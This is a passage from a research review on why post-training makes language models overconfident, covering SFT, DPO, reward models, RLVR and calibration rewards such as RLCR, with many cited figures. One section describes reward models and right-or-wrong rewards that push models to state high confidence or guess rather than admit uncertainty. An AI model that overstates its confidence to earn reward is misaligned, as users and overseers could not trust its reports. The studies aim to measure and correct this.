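Accuracy also limits an overconfident model's calibration error. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average. Among the overconfident models, the researchers found little relation between accuracy and calibration beyond this limit. A stronger post-trained model may have a lower calibration error only because it has less room to be overconfident.

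This overconfidence is weaker evidence for the theory than the good calibration of base models. The theorem links calibration to prediction loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a different objective, but does not rule it out. Overconfidence fits the earlier argument that rewards favour always giving the most likely answer. Developers can change the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that takes into account both whether sampled answers are correct and how much they agree.

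Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps to show which training stage harms calibration. The DPO version had been through SFT first, so its poorer calibration came from DPO. This fits the theory, because DPO drops the prediction loss that SFT keeps.

The base models received the five examples as plain text, and the post-trained models received them in their chat format. The format could explain part of the difference between base and post-trained models, but not the difference between the SFT and DPO versions, since both used the chat format. However, the comparison of SFT and DPO covers only one small model from 2023, with one set of training data.

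Other evidence on which post-training stages damage calibration is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute most of the damage in six open models to instruction tuning and a smaller part to the chat format. In the Apple paper's November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL instruction-tuning", but in their abstract for a 2026 conference they blamed "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording is safer, since most of the post-trained models they tested had gone through several stages.

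### Step-by-step reasoning

Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering. On competition problems, the calibration error of the same three Qwen3 base models rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. These models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself was not the cause.

The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 replies give the right answer and the other 20 give many different wrong ones. The majority answer is right, but the confidence is only 60%. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100%. The confidence is too low only as a forecast of whether the majority answer is right, because a single reply would be right 60% of the time.

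Raising the probability of the right answer from 60% to nearly 100% would reduce the log loss by about 0.51 nats per problem, more than twenty times the reduction in the earlier example. According to the theory, the model cannot achieve this reduction because it would have to steer its first steps towards an answer it has not yet worked out. Reasoning helps for the same reason, since it lets the model reach answers it could not give immediately.

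Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the competition problems. The theory does not explain this difference.

### Can a model foresee its own answers?

The explanation depends on whether a model can predict its answers in advance, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested this separately. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K problem in each of the three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to each model, to produce the model's final answers directly from the question. For the reasoning style, the adapter had to give the answers the model would have reached, without the reasoning.

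Apple's researchers scored each adapter on 2,000 held-out problems by the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the adapter's. A low score means the model's answers are easy to predict. The test can predict whether a model is calibrated without using the correct answers.

Across the 15 combinations of model and style, those with low divergence also had low calibration error. But most of the combinations with high values on both were reasoning runs, and reasoning differs from direct answering in many ways, such as reply length, that could produce the same pattern. The smallest model provides stronger evidence, because its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. However, this is a single point from one model family and one dataset.

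### Later tests of agreement after reasoning

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that the share of a model's replies with the same final answer tracked accuracy well even after long reasoning, while stated confidence did not. They sampled ten replies per prompt from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, and the average reply length ranged from about 290 to 2,400 tokens across datasets. In a separate multiple-choice test, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter.

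These results suggest that a model can be calibrated over meanings even when it probably cannot foresee its answer. Foreseeing the answer may therefore be sufficient for calibration but not necessary. But the two sets of tests are hard to compare directly. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect rather than produce an answer. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even if a model is always 20 points too confident. They also left base models out of this experiment because those models could not do the task well enough, so it cannot show whether post-training made agreement less reliable.

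Agreement among replies is least useful when a model keeps making the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight replies per problem from two post-trained Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on and off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so differences in training could not affect the comparison. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%.

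With the reasoning mode, the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. High agreement on a wrong answer therefore accounts for a larger share of these problems, but there are fewer of them. Althoubi sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes replies agree more than they did in Apple's tests, and did not compare these models with their base versions.

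## Six open models tested with and without the chat format

Researchers usually give base models plain text and post-trained models their chat format, as those at Apple did, so the format could cause some of the overconfidence they measure. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each post-trained model twice on MMLU, once in its chat format and once with the plain text the base model received. They tested six pairs of open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion.

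The confidence came from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The table gives accuracy and ECE for three of the pairs and the average for all six.

| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% / 0.066 | 68.8% / 0.118 | 69.1% / 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% / 0.043 | 69.8% / 0.240 | 73.0% / 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% / 0.062 | 57.0% / 0.384 | 58.1% / 0.421 |
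| Average of six | 68.1% / 0.062 | 71.8% / 0.193 | 72.9% / 0.220 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore occurs even when a post-trained model receives plain text.

The effects differ widely between models. Gemma 3 4B alone accounts for two fifths of the average increase in ECE from post-training. In the two Llama models, the chat format raised ECE about as much as post-training did, by 0.049 against 0.051 in the smaller model and by 0.029 against 0.022 in the larger one. In Qwen3 4B, the format raised it by only 0.002.

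The test may also have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies match multiples of 1/285 to two decimal places, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, the chat format adds only about three correct answers per model. Its effect on ECE is also modest, but it is in the same direction in all six models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted all four options in the ECE, but their values look as if they counted only the chosen one. A model that always gives its chosen option a probability of 100% and is right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.21 if all four options count and 0.42 if only the chosen option counts. Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has an ECE of 0.421. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three set-ups, but it makes comparison with GPT-4's 0.074 unreliable.

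### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

The researchers also asked the models in three ways how sure they were of a given answer. First, the model judged whether the answer was true, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "True". Second, the model stated a percentage. Third, it picked one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

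In a chat format, the answer can appear in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, as part of the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried every option in both places. On average, the models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with "True", 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

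The finding suggests copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there, as a simple fix that needs no retraining. The table gives the six models' average ECE for each way of asking.

| Set-up | Probability of "True" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
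| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the ECE with all three methods. The ECE fell below the base models' level with phrases but stayed above it with the other two methods.

Some of the effect may be an artefact of the design. In ordinary use, an answer in the assistant's turn is the model's own, and these models answer correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. It would therefore be reasonable for a model to assign higher confidence to answers in that position. The MMLU test put all four options there in turn, so the answer in that position was wrong three times out of four. The wording of the stated-confidence prompts also differed, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

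Tests without answer options partly address the first objection, because the model judged a single answer. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, average confidence was still 8 to 20 points higher in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern on MMLU, with ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher.

If a model is far too confident about everything, almost any change that makes it more cautious will lower its ECE, even if it gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the two confidences against each other, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

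### Why stated confidence did well in 2023 and badly here

An ECE of 0.6 for stated percentages looks inconsistent with Tian and colleagues' 2023 finding that stated confidence was often better calibrated than a model's sampling frequencies. The main reason is probably that Tian and colleagues asked for the probability of the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for the probability of every option, including the three wrong ones.

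Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly, and its stated confidence in each chosen answer is 90%. Its ECE is 0.15. If its stated confidence is also 90% when someone proposes any of the other options, the ECE over all four options is 0.65, because only 25% of them are correct, even though the model's confidence in its own choices has not changed.

The post-trained models did something close to this. Their confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%, but with the answer in the assistant's turn, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% (an average of 79% per option), depending on the method. Tian and colleagues' most successful prompt asked for four guesses and their probabilities together, so that the model could weigh them against each other. Here each option had a separate conversation, so nothing made the confidences add up to 100%.

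The high values therefore show that the models accept contradictory answers too readily, but provide little evidence about how reliable a model's confidence is when a user asks about its actual reply. Base models already had this fault, with an average ECE of 0.393 for percentages, and post-training made it worse.

### Instruction tuning or preference training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the damage to "instruction tuning", a term they use for everything that separates a released chat model from its base. Their models had been through several stages of post-training, and the comparison cannot show which stage caused it. Earlier studies that tried to identify the stage reached different answers.

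*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked the calibration of Meta's LLaMA-7B through instruction tuning and then RLHF. The tests were MMLU, predicting the next token of ordinary text, and completing names in sentences from Wikipedia. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and further passes over the training data worsened it more. Three passes of RLHF afterwards made no significant difference.

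Training on Alpaca, a set of requests and replies generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than training on an equally large sample from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar to each other. After one pass over the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but later passes undid this.

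Instruction tuning still uses the prediction loss from pretraining, but that loss favours calibration only on text the model has not yet trained on. Training on the same replies three times can make a model overconfident about them. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that calibration mostly improved during pretraining as Pythia, a family of base models, trained for longer on a large and varied body of text.

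Their finding about RLHF is weaker. They trained the RLHF model only through a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. In their instruction-tuning runs, an adapter prevented most of the damage, and extra passes often raised the ECE by only about 0.001. RLHF might have done more harm if it had changed all the weights. RLHF also started from a model that training on Alpaca had already made overconfident, which may have left less room for harm.

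### Learning a format and learning an answer

A second explanation is that post-training teaches two things at once. A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to settle on a form of reply, such as starting with a letter, and on an answer. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, write the probability of a reply as a product:

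probability of reply = probability of its format × probability of the answer, given that format

Suppose a base model starts its reply with a letter 40% of the time, and picks B in 70% of those replies. The probability of B as the next token is then only 28%, so the model looks underconfident. A few solved examples in the prompt raise the chance that the reply starts with a letter to nearly 100%, while B's share of those replies stays at 70%. This matches the finding by He and colleagues that Llama and Llama 2 base models were poorly calibrated without examples and much better calibrated with five.

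By contrast, the post-trained versions readily began their answers with a letter, but were overconfident whether or not the prompt included examples. He et al. also tested 7-billion-parameter models after successive stages of training. Average confidence rose at every stage, in both supervised tuning and preference training, regardless of whether accuracy improved.

They argue that developers want to change only the first factor but change both. To test this, they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to recognize duplicate questions, with the options written as "(A)" and "(B)", and then measured its calibration on MMLU. In one version, the loss counted only the opening bracket, so the model learned the format without learning which option to choose. Without examples, its accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU were close to those of the base model with five examples. When the loss counted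 the letter, with or without the bracket, the model became overconfident.

This is the most direct evidence that instruction tuning can change how a model replies without harming its calibration, but the case is very artificial. He and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to separate the two factors in free text, where no single token carries the format.

They also tried Anthropic's fixed temperature of 2.5 on Llama 2 70B Chat. It was a strong baseline across their seven tasks, but the best temperature varied widely between tasks, which would be expected if post-training sharpens some kinds of answers more than others.

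### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause in the reward model. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test in which one reply is known to be better, and added a line stating a confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They picked the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

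When two replies differed only in their stated confidence, the reward model ArmoRM scored the more confident one higher in 97% of cases for good replies and 87% for bad ones. When neither reply stated a confidence, it scored the better reply higher 92% of the time. When the better reply stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, it scored the worse reply higher in 59% of cases. A DPO model, which can also rank replies, had a milder bias and ranked the more confident reply higher in about 60% of otherwise identical pairs.

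A model trained on such rewards could therefore gain by stating high confidence regardless of what it knew. Leng and colleagues trained two models with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and write that stated confidence became less well calibrated than in the instruction-tuned models they started from. Their results only partly support this, since ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons, three in the Llama model and eight in the Mistral model.

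ECE is a poor measure of PPO's effect on confidence here because PPO also changed accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised the Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Its average confidence must therefore have risen slightly, from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so its calibration improved only because it answered more questions correctly.

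The ordinary PPO run also had no prompts requesting a confidence, so there were no stated numbers for the reward model's preference to affect. In another run with the same reward model, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included this request. ECE ended above its starting level in 15 comparisons, equal to it in one and below it in eight. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the ordinary run provides, despite the eight decreases.

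Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

new reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − recent average) × (*s* − 0.5)

where *r* is the reward for the reply without its stated confidence, and *s* is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward of a better-than-average reply and lowers that of a worse one. Compared with ordinary PPO, the first repair reduced ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons and the second in all 24.

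### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, also blame training on preferences, but for a different reason. They define preference collapse as a model favouring the preferred reply more strongly than people do, as in the earlier example of raters and a 60/40 base model. They propose that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

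The researchers measured an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.142 and 0.201 in four models trained on preferences, using a mixture of three multiple-choice tests. These figures show that such models can be badly calibrated, but not how often, because the researchers chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. They also did not show directly that models whose preferences had collapsed more were more overconfident.

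Their repair complicates the case against supervised training because it was itself supervised training. They trained the four models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letters, using the ordinary prediction loss. ECE fell to 0.024–0.065 on new questions from the same tests. On a science test left out of the training, it fell from 0.085–0.132 to 0.022–0.069. Accuracy rose slightly in all eight comparisons.

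### How the designs could produce different answers

He and colleagues found that supervised training on answer letters caused overconfidence, while Xiao and colleagues found that it corrected it. The results may differ because Xiao and colleagues trained on the kind of question they tested, whereas He and colleagues trained on a simple task with two options and tested on MMLU, which is much harder and more varied. Prediction loss favours calibration on questions like those in the training data. A model that learns to assign high probabilities to its answers on an easy task may keep doing so on a difficult one.

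Differences in study design could plausibly explain the other disagreements too. Leng and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and measured stated confidence, so their experiment cannot show whether instruction tuning had already harmed the token probabilities that Zhu and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues could have missed harm from RLHF because of the adapter. Apple's Mistral-7B comparison points to DPO instead, but it measured agreement between free-text answers.

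These results are consistent with several causes acting together. Repeated passes over a small set of replies can make a model too sure of its answers, a preference objective can then increase that confidence, and training with a reward model can separately lead it to state high confidence numbers. He and colleagues' finding that confidence rose at every stage fits this account best. How much each stage contributes probably depends on the data and on how far training moves the weights, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

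### Instruction tuning in many languages

Newer evidence confirms that instruction tuning can harm calibration even without preference training. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on each of two instruction sets and tested them on two translated versions of MMLU, one in 42 languages and one in 29. The table gives ECE on the 42-language test. Label smoothing, in the last column, spreads a small part of the training target evenly over all possible tokens, so that training rewards certainty less.

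| Model and instruction set | Base | Tuned | Tuned with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

The same instruction set increased ECE by 0.266 in Gemma 2 2B and by 0.012 in Mistral 7B, so the starting model matters at least as much as the data. On the 29-language test, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13, while its accuracy rose from 24% to 28% or 31%.

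Instruction tuning also harmed calibration in languages absent from the instruction data. In Yoruba, it raised the model's confidence but left accuracy unchanged, because the model had learned to be more confident in general. Label smoothing reduced ECE in every case Huang and colleagues tried, with little or no loss of accuracy, which supports the idea that ordinary instruction tuning rewards too much certainty.

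### Mixed results on open-ended questions

Nearly all this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. One of its datasets has 421 general-knowledge questions, each in a four-option form and an open-ended form. Post-training made calibration significantly worse by many measures on the multiple-choice form, but improved it by some measures on the open-ended form.

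This does not contradict Apple's free-text results, which were based on agreement among many sampled answers. Moore and colleagues used a single answer and calculated quantities such as the average entropy of its tokens, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such a number can rise and fall with the chance of being right without being an estimate of that chance, so a smaller gap between the two may partly reflect the scale used. Post-training also reduced accuracy on the open-ended questions, which changes the confidence levels that would be calibrated.

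In the same study, Moore and colleagues tested whether the models were less certain on multiple-choice questions where people disagreed more, measured by how evenly people's answers were spread. On the general-knowledge questions, the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was weak to moderate in most models, and by nearly every measure it was lower after post-training. On opinion questions from a survey game, the correlation was statistically significant but very weak.

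### A confidence signal that survives post-training

A model could be overconfident because post-training has erased its internal information about its uncertainty, or only because it no longer expresses that information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested part of this question by changing the internal activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, in 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

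They first asked each base model to rate its confidence on the same questions under 11 instructions, some encouraging caution and some certainty. For each question, they took the average activations behind ratings above 75% and subtracted the average behind ratings below 25%. The average of these differences across questions is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to stating high confidence. Because they compared ratings of the same question, the effects of its difficulty and topic largely cancel out.

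They then added multiples of the base model's direction to the activations of its post-trained version while that version stated its confidence. The table gives the average stated confidence.

| Post-trained model | Direction subtracted (−0.75) | No change | Direction added (+0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

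The direction from the base model still worked in all three, so post-training had not removed or completely rearranged this part of the model. But the direction controls only what the model states, so pushing every answer down to 11% would make Llama cautious without making it calibrated.

For calibration, the adjustment has to depend on the question. Miao and Ungar found that a linear classifier could use a model's activations to estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly. In the Qwen base model, the activation direction for accuracy was almost unrelated to the direction for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This may explain why the confidence that base models state is also poorly calibrated, even when their token probabilities are well calibrated.

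The researchers then used the accuracy estimate to choose how strongly to steer each answer. On competition mathematics, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. These results appear to be for the base models. The steering test did not measure whether the accuracy signal survives post-training as well as the confidence direction does, so it is unclear whether the same method would improve calibration in the post-trained versions.

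## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

Leng and colleagues traced part of the overconfidence in post-trained models to reward models that prefer confident replies. RLVR also makes models more confident, even though it uses a program instead of a reward model to check whether each answer is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in Qwen3-8B as it was trained on mathematics problems.

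The training run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model wrote eight replies to each problem, and GRPO raised the probability of replies that scored above the average of the eight and lowered the probability of the others. The run lasted about 120 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so most replies ended up with nearly the same high confidence. The table gives averages over five sets of test problems, four of them from American mathematics competitions. Overconfidence error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins where confidence is higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't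 help tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR damages calibration, although ECE improved for both kinds of confidence because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. The evidence that wrong answers stayed confident is that overconfidence error rose for token probabilities and AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence.

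The confidence and ECE figures are also inconsistent. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 60.4% would give an ECE of at least 0.376, not 0.248. The confidence and ECE figures must therefore come from different questions or different calculations. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of a reply's token probabilities. Over a thousand tokens, that product could reach 0.88 only if the tokens averaged about 0.9999, so the figure is more likely an average per token. Such an average measures how predictable the wording is, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right.

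Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained and was overconfident before the experiment began. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one further training stage and does not compare a base model with its post-trained version.

### Confidence rises even where accuracy does not

Three other groups measured stated confidence before and after RLVR, on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B Base on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two Cohere models,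 also on mathematics.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base, six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight mathematics tests | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight other tests | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 |
| Cohere 7B, mathematics | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 |
| Cohere 7B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 |

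ECE fell or hardly changed on the kind of question used in training, but rose in all three models on other questions. The models' average confidence, calculated by adding ECE to accuracy on the assumption that they are overconfident throughout, suggests why. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tests, but its accuracy rose substantially only on HotpotQA. The Cohere model's stated confidence rose from about 78% to nearly 100% on GPQA, where it was right less than 40% of the time.

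### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a problem correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores 0.

GRPO turns this difference into a training signal by subtracting the group's average reward from each reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight replies are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right reply scores +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A reply that admits uncertainty gets the same −0.58 as a confident mistake, so training discourages both equally. If all eight replies earn 0, the group provides no training signal.

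Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks. They show that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that on most current benchmarks, a model that always guesses when unsure would outrank an otherwise identical model that reports its uncertainty correctly.

For this reason, they doubt that adding more tests for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) will help while the most prominent benchmarks reward guessing. They want those benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to adopt the deductions and stated confidence thresholds described earlier. When the threshold is stated, a model can do best at every threshold by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds it. When the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends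 on the deduction.

Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks are scored but did not train models under different scoring rules, so their argument depends on how far developers optimize for benchmarks. RLVR optimizes for the same scoring rule directly by using it as the training reward.

They also explain why a calibrated base model makes false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal probability is calibrated, but any date it names is almost certainly wrong. Post-training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong rewards discourage this.

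For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain on its own, and only the disagreement between them showed the model's uncertainty.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can counter overconfidence by subtracting a Brier score from the reward, as mentioned earlier. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the model states a confidence *q* after its answer, and the reward becomes

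reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

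For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 when it states 100%. If the model switches to an answer with a 30% chance of being right and states 30%, the average reward is 0.09.

The reward for correctness is essential because, without it, the expected reward for an honest report is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest both when the answer is certainly right and when it is certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without the correctness reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero.

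A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but under it an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less reward on average than a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In a toy task of predicting random draws from five options, a model trained with this penalty nearly always gave an invalid answer, while the Brier version was right 34% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

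In the main experiment, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, close to the 63.0% from RLVR, and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other tests, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR. RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this improved calibration less than the reward did. With the same analysis, the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

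### Refinements from 2026

Later methods also reward accurate confidence but change how the model learns it. The table compares three of them with RLVR and RLCR on mathematics, giving accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence. The three studies used different tests, so figures cannot be compared across studies.

| Refinement | RLVR | RLCR | With the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence, Qwen3-8B | 57.4% / 0.372 | 56.5% / 0.139 | 60.8% / 0.128 |
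| Better starting confidence, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% / 0.315 | 65.3% / 0.145 | 67.2% / 0.086 |
| Confidence before and after reasoning, Cohere 7B | 78.9% / 0.211 | 78.6% / 0.092 | 78.0% / 0.028 |
| Confidence before and after reasoning, Cohere 30B | 83.3% / 0.162 | 82.6% / 0.029 | 81.7% / 0.022 |

Ma and colleagues proposed separate rewards because they believe that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict during training. When a model is overconfident, they argue, an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, which worsens calibration. Their proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the effect on calibration, so it ignores that higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

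The other studies found little or no loss of accuracy from RLCR on mathematics. In Ma and colleagues' own test, the average loss was 0.9 percentage points when both models had to state a confidence. The loss was larger on one difficult competition, AIME 2024, where accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with RLVR. The formula for the expected reward suggests another possible reason for the loss: when *p* is below 50%, an improvement in *p* earns less under RLCR than under RLVR, so the model has less incentive to improve on hard problems.

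In this method, the correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence. The target for the confidence is the average of the reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of all eight replies that were right. Removing the separation between the two rewards reduced accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258.

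The penalty in this method is the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of replies are right and the model cannot tell which. The target is then 0.85 for right replies and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its average penalty by always stating 85%. The low ECE shows that this did not ruin calibration in practice, but the reward does not guarantee good calibration.

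Wang and colleagues instead changed the model before reinforcement learning. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% is right. They therefore first trained the model on its own replies, with the stated confidences replaced by better ones and balanced across the whole range. The model learned reasoning only from the correct replies, but it learned confidence from all of them.

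This preparation reduced average ECE for all five calibration methods tested, on both mathematics and other subjects. For RLCR, ECE on other subjects fell from 0.312 to 0.182. A narrow starting range may also explain why RLCR worked less well when Damani and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with RLVR and still 0.23 with RLCR.

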